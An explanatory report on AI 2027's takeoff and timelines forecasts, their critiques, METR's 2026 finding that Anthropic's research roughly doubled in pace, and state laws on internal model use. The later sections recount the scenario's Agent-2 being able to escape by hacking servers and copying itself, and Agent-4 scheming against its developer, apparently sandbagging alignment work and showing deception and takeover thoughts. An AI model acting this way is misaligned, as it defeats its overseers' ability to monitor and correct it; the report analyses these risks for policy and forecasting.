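| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

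The first step takes four human-only years. At a multiplier of 5, that much research would take 0.8 years, and at a multiplier of 25 it would take 0.16. The simulation raises the multiplier exponentially from 5 to 25 as the work proceeds, which gives

(4 / 5) × (1 − 5/25) / ln(25/5) ≈ 0.40 years,

or nearly five months. There is also the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder turns out to be a superhuman AI researcher already, in which case the step takes no time. Including it lowers the median to about 0.3 years.

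The four-year estimate blends several guesses. OpenBrain may only need new training tasks that teach the missing skills, which would take human engineers about two years. If those tasks need much more compute, or if the gap is a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, closing it would take about five years. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose years over decades partly because game-playing AI had overcome similar barriers within about ten years.

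Kokotajlo and Lifland used a formula for the second step. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best human researcher as the best is above the median. They assume that the field will have done about 10 years' worth of research when AI matches the median researcher, and that humans would need another 5 to build an AI that matches the best, which multiplies the total by 1.5. Going twice as far again means multiplying by 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to almost 34, so the second step takes 19 years' worth of research. This result is very sensitive to the guess of 5 years. If it were 10, each jump would double the total, and the step would take 60 years.

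In the nine months from March to December 2027, the company in the story does research that would take humans alone 118 years. AI 2027 describes that pace as roughly a median guess and allows a fivefold margin in either direction, so the climb from research engineer to superintelligence could take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years. The supplement gives a far wider range. Assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, its 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

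Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters at FutureSearch, who expected the first step to take 0.55 years rather than 0.3, and the second to take a year rather than 0.3. On those estimates, OpenBrain would get its superintelligent AI researcher in late 2028 instead of November 2027.

### The case against the takeoff model

Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years are the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask people about them. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay on the takeoff model, also calls the reasoning behind the first step "educated guesswork".

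Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that nobody can speed up limit the speed of the whole. Aschenbrenner also had to answer this objection. In AI research, gathering human data might be such a part. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that research isn't a fixed list of chores. An AI with superb taste could more than double the pace of research even if half of the work took as long as before, because the company would learn more from each experiment. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one of the forecast's authors added that the milestones should cover everything researchers and engineers now do at these companies to make AI better at AI research. An AI that still needed people for some essential task wouldn't count as a superhuman AI researcher. This requirement answers the objection to the multiplier of 25, but it makes the milestone harder to reach, and the forecast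 has the least evidence for how long that will take.

A more serious disagreement concerns diminishing returns. Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model of takeoff influenced the team, measures them with r, the number of times the value of the AIs' labour doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each improvement helps bring the next one sooner if r is above 1, but progress slows down if r is below 1, even with AIs doing the research.

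Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for r is about 4. They report that Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and later fell to 1.2. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data, and that a software-driven takeoff would end before making AI ten times more efficient.

The dates depend heavily on r. With r at 4, the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher requires about 19 human-only years of work and takes 0.3 calendar years. If r is 2 and the other inputs stay the same, the formula gives about 89 human-only years and 1.4 calendar years. If r is 1.2, it gives about 520 human-only years and eight calendar years, even with a multiplier that climbs from 25 to 250.

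The argument for a higher number is that Davidson mostly measures how much less compute newer methods need to match an older AI. This misses abilities that older methods could hardly have reached with any amount of compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would never match the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for such gains, and they think he should add more. They may be right, but they admit that these gains are harder to measure, so the fast takeoff depends on a number that nobody has measured well.

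The team's later model splits r into two parts that are easier to study. Lifland explained on the AXRP podcast that the first is how much research taste improves with each tenfold gain in software efficiency, and the second is how much more research the next tenfold gain requires. Progress keeps accelerating if the first is larger than the second, which is the same as r being above 1. The team estimates the first from surveys and from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability in other fields, and the second from the history of AI progress since the 2010s.

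### The case against the timelines model

The takeoff forecast starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027. That date comes from a separate model in the AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which relies heavily on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds a given share of the time. This length is the AI's time horizon. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that.

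The most detailed attack on this model came in June 2025 from a computational physicist who writes as titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal went through the code as well as the write-up. The forecasters had given a probability of 40% or more to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. They started it at a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. All the doublings, however many there are, then fit into

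4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting horizon. An AI that could only do nanosecond tasks would get there as soon as one that could do 15-minute tasks. When a Reddit user reran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

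Titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data. They matched the past about equally well, but one predicted an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Eleven data points are too few to tell which curve is right. In six stories that arguably fitted the same data, the superhuman coder's arrival ranged from less than a year away to never.

Some of the problems were plain mistakes. The model assumed that AI was already speeding up research by about 10%, but running its formula backwards gave a speed multiplier of around 0.6 for 2022, as if AI had made research much slower. The write-up described fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, but the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen by judgment. A graph the team had shared widely as AI 2027's prediction didn't come from the model.

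Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty and apologised for the graph, which the team later replaced. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* gave a fuller answer that December. Fixing the error in the speed-up formula moved the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with a few of the team's own, moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

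They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. They also argued that going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks should take fewer new skills than going from one-minute to two-minute tasks, because very long tasks all depend on the same abilities, such as planning and noticing mistakes.

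This is a good argument that growth in time horizons will speed up eventually, but it doesn't show when. In their first reply to titotal, Lifland and Kokotajlo had conceded that their choice of curve was "fairly arbitrary". Lifland later told AXRP that forecasts like this will depend on people's intuitions until the field finds a trend that most people agree on how to extend. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed titotal's work but argued that it sometimes demanded too close a fit with past data. Even so, titotal showed that the early date depended heavily on the curve, and that the forecasters had chosen its shape largely by judgment.

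The interview also revealed an error in the old model, in which doubling researchers' speed with AI also doubled the rate of software progress. This left out the fact that researchers make the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more work. The takeoff supplement mostly avoids the error, because its estimates of how many years humans would need without AI are supposed to include this growing difficulty.

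In December 2025 the team replaced both models with a single one, described in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model puts full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because in it AI speeds up research less before that point. Lifland told AXRP that a later start would probably also mean a slower takeoff, because if automating coding takes more compute and better algorithms than the team expected, the steps after it probably will too.

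## Has AI research sped up as the scenarios said it would?

By late 2026, some of the scenarios' predictions about takeoff could be checked against events. Much of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and most of it comes from the company's own records and staff. It bears on three claims that people often treat as one: that AI is speeding up AI research, that the speed-up is self-reinforcing, and that it will produce superintelligence within about a year.

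### How AI 2027 did in its first year

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares how fast each measurable quantity moved with the pace the scenario predicted, scoring 1 for on schedule and 0.5 for half as fast. Averaging across categories of quantities gave between 0.58 and 0.66, which Lifland and Kokotajlo reported as roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75% (the median is 84%), but they consider that a worse guide. In July 2026, after a preliminary look at newer data, they raised the 65% estimate to about 75%.

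| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real software bugs. The best score was 72% when the story began and was predicted to rise by 13 points, but it rose by only 2.5. For time horizons, the result depends on which prediction is used. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the team's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the erroneous graph that titotal had criticised.

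The authors also judged that AI's boost to software research was behind schedule. They had lowered their estimate of that boost for early 2025, so their estimate for the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of the scenario. Both numbers are estimates rather than measurements. Revenue and test scores are much easier to check, but they are weak evidence of how fast research is going.

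In the story, the takeoff lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, these become 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in compute and staff to slow. At 75% of the pace, the same calculation gives August 2027 to December 2028.

### The forecasts move later, then earlier

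The team's December 2025 model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than before. Thomas Kwa of METR then built a simpler version with eight parameters. It predicted 99% automation of AI research in around 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), instead moved the forecasts earlier. It estimates when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

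The forecasters cut their estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) because METR had revised its measurements and new models, including Claude Opus 4.6, stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of task he thinks an automated coder must handle from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at his new rate.

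In August 2026 the team added methods based on revenue and on how much AI helps researchers. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, then put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. Less than three months later, the whole team expected one in 2027. A report on Anthropic did the most to change their minds.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, interviewed some fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown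 calls* (2026), METR accepts no payment from AI companies but uses tokens they provide.

The main public measurement is growth in AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the historical rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

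The result depends on the method, and other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures are understated, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing an unchanged trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, but he argues that this interpretation fails once internal models are included. An earlier analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, found a similar change in Anthropic's data. If the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast.

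A benchmark index can show that models are getting better at well-defined tasks sooner. It is a weaker guide to progress on messy work, and METR notes that models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to see. Outsiders also can't check the rest of METR's case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's and Anthropic's researchers had all of the evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret it.

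### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps about 80 percent" in Bot Mutiny's paraphrase. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but thinks other factors helped when the pace first picked up in late 2025. The AIs can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own, though staff described "signs of life". The acceleration therefore still comes mostly from people working faster with AI, as OpenBrain's researchers do in the early part of AI 2027.

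A change in how models are trained is a good rival explanation for at least part of the jump. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the public index also began rising about twice as fast in 2024. Coding agents were then too weak to be the cause. The usual explanation is that OpenAI had started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor about a year later, perhaps for the same reason. Epoch AI, which maintains the public index, found acceleration on three of four capability measures and linked it to reasoning models.

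This is a serious objection to using the index to measure how much AI has helped. It weakens METR's 80% less, because that figure concerns why progress is still fast now and METR based it on more than the index. But Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80%, so the public cannot decide between the two explanations.

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) tests METR's guess by estimating how much faster the researchers themselves would have to be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so doubling overall progress means finding them about 2 to 3 times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times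 as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra guesses that it now takes about a tenfold boost to labour to keep the doubled pace going.

Anthropic staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, which fits surprisingly well. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR survey published in May 2026, respondents said AI had made their work a median of three times faster but only 1.4 to 2 times more valuable, and METR gave tentative reasons to doubt even that. METR's review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, published the same month, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its size and framing.

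Counts of code are less subjective, though they measure only part of the job. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that the new code is as good as the old. Under these assumptions, each researcher is 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as productive in a standard economic model. For Cotra's tenfold boost, the other half of the job would have to go 12.5 times as fast, since (8 × 12.5)^0.5 = 10. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, according to the online version of the note.

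People also disagree about how to convert productivity into progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity boost roughly ten times the one it then observed, or about 40 times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a boost that large would do much more than double the pace. Under Anthropic's conversion, a tenfold productivity boost would be far too small to explain METR's finding, but under Cotra's it would be about right.

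Anthropic has also published a graph showing what share of its research and development tasks falls at each level of automation over time. Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, calls the change over twelve months a paradigm shift. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

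The graph is good evidence that AI does more of the work than it did a year ago. But the company classifies its own tasks, and the graph measures the share of tasks AI does, not how fast research is progressing. If the remaining tasks are the hardest to automate, as Aschenbrenner expected the last tenth of the job to be, extending the trend in a straight line will predict full automation too early.

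Company estimates need outside checking for another reason. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's reviewers agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

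### From twice as fast to "5 months ahead"

Five days after METR published, the AI 2027 team revised its forecast. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone. If AI supplies 80% of a doubling, measured on a multiplicative scale, it gives a speed-up of 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74 times, which is close to their estimate. The same calculation over METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives 1.2 to 2.4.

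They then compare the 1.7 with the speed-up in the story and conclude that the real one is "5 months ahead". Another comparison would put reality roughly on schedule. AI 2027 counts algorithms as half of progress, so an overall speed-up of 1.7 needs a progress multiplier of 2.4. The story's multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 3 in January 2027, so on a smooth path it would pass 2.4 around September 2026. However, the multiplier compares research with and without AI from the same starting point, while METR's figure compares today's pace with the past, when easier improvements were available. The multiplier behind an observed 1.7 is therefore probably higher than 2.4, which makes a lead more plausible.

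Either way, this seems at odds with the 75% grade. If the graded measures kept to that pace, they had covered about 14 of the scenario's first 19 months by November 2026, leaving them about five months behind. Progress could be behind the scenario on benchmarks and valuations but ahead of it on research speed, though the research speed result, the more favourable of the two, has less public evidence.

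The team's model had not predicted this. In August, even its most aggressive version, Kokotajlo's, gave a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November. Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of AI 2040, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland and colleagues conclude that the forecast was badly off, rather than the measurement, though they could not determine why.

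The forecasters tried several ways of estimating when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. They now define this milestone as the point where a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the old model's runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
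| Extend the research boost gained per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Extend the labour boost that staff report | mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down substantially. The agreement between their methods is limited reassurance, because the methods draw heavily on data from the same company. The earliest date also comes from a model that had just matched the new evidence poorly. Filtering the model's runs keeps the few that happened to be fast enough, even if they were fast for the wrong reasons. When the team also required those runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

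### OpenAI's pretraining record

Later that November OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, perplexity, which reflects how well a model in pretraining predicts the next token of a text. Perplexity is lower when the model gives higher probability to the token that actually comes next, and its logarithm is the model's loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common measure for developers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes him acknowledging that publishing it would give competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

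*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the losses are measured in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a new model gives to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

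Loss is harder to saturate than a benchmark, but the steep part of the curve covers less than a year, the test text is all code from one company, and the curve doesn't show who or what made the models better. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous commenter gw argues that ordinary human research explains most of the drop. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around the break as the combined result of two years of research. A company catching up on delayed improvements and larger training runs would produce the same break without automated researchers. The AI 2027 team's own grading fits this account, since the team estimated that, as of February 2026, no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5 a year earlier.

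Loss also misses much of what makes recent models capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) pointed this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which responded with Anthropic's own curve. The effect can be large. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

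The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke its trend but broad capability indices, including Epoch's, stayed on theirs. To explain the gap, METR researchers hypothesized in a lightly reviewed note on December 5 that models differ in how well they use a long run of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Until someone explains the gap, the sevenfold figure is weak evidence that AI is automating research at OpenAI, though it shows that pretraining has improved much faster there.

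### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

AI could double the pace of research once without causing a takeoff, which requires each gain to bring the next one sooner, even without faster growth in compute. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour means more research effort, and more effort produces better AI.

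He changed his view most on the first link, because Anthropic gained a great deal of research labour from what the index counts as only two years of improvement. He changed his view on the second only slightly. Progress doubled while training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour hardly helps without extra chips. But this doesn't test the view he finds more plausible, that a shortage of chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

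The third link looks a bit stronger too, because some of the late-2025 acceleration came from progress being easier than expected. Davidson argues that even people who doubt AI's role can't dismiss the loop entirely. If AI didn't provide the extra labour, ordinary research effort must have become more productive, unless hiring or compute for experiments also sped up.

He says he has updated moderately towards a self-sustaining acceleration, that "it could still go either way", and that he is less bullish than the AI 2027 team. The data support his caution. A self-sustaining loop should make progress keep getting faster, but METR's headline result compares only two periods, too few to show this, and nostalgebraist sees roughly straight lines before and after Anthropic's break. Cotra's argument gives some reason to suspect a hidden loop. If easy improvements are running out sooner and human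 staff are growing at the old rate, AI's contribution must keep rising just to keep progress on a straight line. That inference holds only if AI is the main cause of the speed-up, and outsiders can't inspect that part of METR's case.

### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra says that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson's simple model also gives about a year, but only if better software alone can sustain the acceleration, which he considers unsettled.

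The projected speed-up for November 2027 depends on which quantity is extrapolated. The team puts the pace of progress at 1.2 times normal in May 2026 and 1.7 times normal in November. That is 1.42-fold growth in six months, and another year of growth at that rate would bring the pace to 3.4 times normal. The part above the normal pace grew 3.5-fold, from 0.2 to 0.7, and extrapolating that instead would bring the total to 9.6. Between November 2026 and November 2027, Anthropic would make about two and a half years of ordinary progress in the first case and four in the second. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is already moving about 25 times as fast as normal by September 2027.

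The forecast of superintelligence within a year depends on a steeper curve, which nobody has yet observed. Two data points can't rule one out, and full automation might produce one. Lifland and colleagues themselves give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which would still fall short of superintelligence.

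## Why do the strongest models stay inside the company, and who finds out?

The public knows METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up only because the company gave METR access and allowed it to publish part of what it found. In the AI 2027 scenario, nobody publishes such a report. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 and Agent-3 for months without releasing either, and the public first hears of Agent-4 from a newspaper.

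### Why OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself

In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive if it escaped, by hacking into servers, installing copies of itself and avoiding detection. The tests measure only its ability to do this, not whether it would try. OpenBrain cites the danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2. The AI Futures Project puts "responsibly" in scare quotes when describing this decision, and says the company actually wants to focus on its own research.

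Agent-2 triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. Chips that serve customers can't run research copies or experiments, and competitors who rented Agent-2 would get some of the same speed-up. Keeping the model in-house also makes it harder for rivals to learn what OpenBrain has achieved.

What happens in July suggests that danger was never the deciding reason. Trailing American companies release AIs nearly as good as the automated coder OpenBrain had in January, and OpenBrain responds with Agent-3-mini, a weaker version of Agent-3 that costs a tenth as much. Outside evaluators get it a week before release. One of them trains it further on public data about biological weapons, and it then gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions for designing one. OpenBrain releases it anyway. (In the story, the model is very hard to trick into misbehaving while it runs on OpenBrain's own servers,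 so terrorists can't get much out of it.)

OpenBrain's earlier releases are also responses to competition. Agent-1 comes out in early 2026, after several public models have caught up with its predecessor, and Agent-1-mini comes out late that year, when others again seem to be closing in. How far public models lag behind internal ones therefore depends a good deal on how close the competition is. OpenBrain also needs revenue. It spends $40 billion on compute in 2026 and takes in $35 billion, so it can't withhold everything for long unless investors cover the difference.

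*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, predicts that real AI companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, and describes their incentives to hold them back. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. As research speeds up, the public can fall further behind even if companies become no more secretive. At twice the ordinary pace of research, a six-month delay hides a year's worth of ordinary progress. At 5.5 times, OpenBrain's overall pace in June 2027, it hides nearly three years' worth.

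### Who knows what, and when

| Date in AI 2027 | Who learns what |
|---|---|
| January 2027 | Agent-2's immediate team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and Chinese spies know its full abilities |
| February | OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute; China steals the weights |
| May | The President and his advisers have seen an early Agent-3; Britain's AI Security Institute has not |
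| July | The public gets Agent-3-mini |
| August | America's closest intelligence allies get limited access to Agent-3; China has already learned its design and the plans for Agent-4 |
| September | OpenBrain's alignment researchers circulate a memo on signs that Agent-4 is working against the company |
| October | A whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times |

China hears about Agent-4 before America's allies can use Agent-3. OpenBrain's secrecy works poorly against China, the rival it fears most, though it improves once the government catches the last spy in August. It is much better at keeping people who might have objected from finding out. Congress starts issuing subpoenas only after the leak, and European leaders call for a pause at about the same time.

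The British institute does not find out about Agent-3. OpenBrain had promised to share models with it before deployment, but counted only external deployment, so the promise did not cover a model kept inside the company.

This gap was realistic when the scenario came out. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that many companies' safety policies, and much of the work of outside evaluators, concentrated on tests before public release. Manufacturers also test cars and toys before selling them, because the main risk is to the customer, but an AI model can do harm without having any customers. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 within weeks of its internal debut, and Agent-4 schemes against its own developer, OpenBrain, which has released neither model.

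### The warning comes from a leak

From early 2027, some officials know a lot about OpenBrain's models, mostly because OpenBrain briefs them. It wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, the only body that could stop it. The briefings make officials more eager to stay ahead. The Defense Department sees the models as a decisive advantage in cyberwarfare, and the White House demands better security.

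OpenBrain does not give officials a fair account of the doubts inside the company. In April, its researchers disagree about what Agent-3 is trying to do and have no way to check. When the President asks in August whether the AIs are on America's side, OpenBrain assures him that they are thoroughly tested and fully obedient.

In September the safety team asks OpenBrain's leaders to stop using Agent-4 until the team can run more tests. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. The leak then makes the dispute public. After the backlash, the White House puts government employees on an Oversight Committee with OpenBrain's leaders, and the two endings differ in how that committee votes. The leak happens in both endings, so it makes a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee one.

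AI 2027 therefore assumes that the decisive warning comes from one employee who breaks the rules, and that no reporting requirement would have produced it. Events in the scenario make such a leak hard to rely on. In May, new security rules lead OpenBrain to sideline or fire people sympathetic to AI safety, fearing they might become whistleblowers. In August, the government taps employees' communications. These measures are aimed partly at spies, but they would also deter or expose someone planning to send a memo to a newspaper.

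The White House was already growing nervous before October, so officials might have stepped in even without the leak, though probably later. Agent-4 speeds up algorithmic research about 50 times, so each month of delay would allow more than four years' worth of research at the ordinary pace.

### What the law requires about internal use

Since AI 2027 came out, California has passed a law that directly addresses internal use. SB 53, enacted in September 2025 and in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenBrain would easily qualify, since training Agent-1 takes 40 times the compute threshold.

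*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), available in AGORA, defines "deploy" much as OpenBrain does, as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so OpenBrain would not have to publish one for Agent-2, which it never releases.

But SB 53 adds separate duties for models that stay in-house. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally" and how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

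The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading its developer's or user's control.

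The public doesn't see the summaries, because they are exempt from California's public records law and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to publish these assessments. The California Legislature's analysis lists the removal of that requirement among the late changes. Another late change cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is about fifteen minutes of OpenBrain's revenue in 2026.

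New York's RAISE Act copies most of this but differs in the details, as the text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
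|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No |
| Summaries of internal-use risks | Every three months, confidential | Every three months, confidential |
| Changing that schedule | Developer specifies a reasonable one | State office must agree |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or having facts that support a reasonable belief |
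| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Section on whistleblowers | Yes | No |

New York also lets its office pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's law allows this for incident reports and employees' reports but doesn't mention the summaries. Illinois has enacted a similar law covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

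European rules might not apply to OpenBrain's research. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) warn that the EU AI Act may not cover internal use outside the EU. They also find that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, like SB 53, reveals little about how far a company has automated its research.

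### Would these rules have caught Agent-4?

In January 2027, OpenBrain would have to report in its next summary to California that Agent-2 might escape and survive, if it treated this finding as an assessment of catastrophic risk. A few state officials might then know by spring. They would not necessarily learn that Agent-2 had tripled the pace of research, because speed isn't one of the risks the law lists.

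The theft of Agent-2 in February wouldn't count as a critical safety incident in either state, because both laws include theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenBrain tells the White House, but it would have no duty to tell California.

It is less clear whether Agent-4 would have to be reported. Both laws require a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenBrain's researchers suspect something like this in September. They find that adding noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if it had been deliberately holding back. Their probes of its internal workings also keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover, though the probes sometimes give false alarms.

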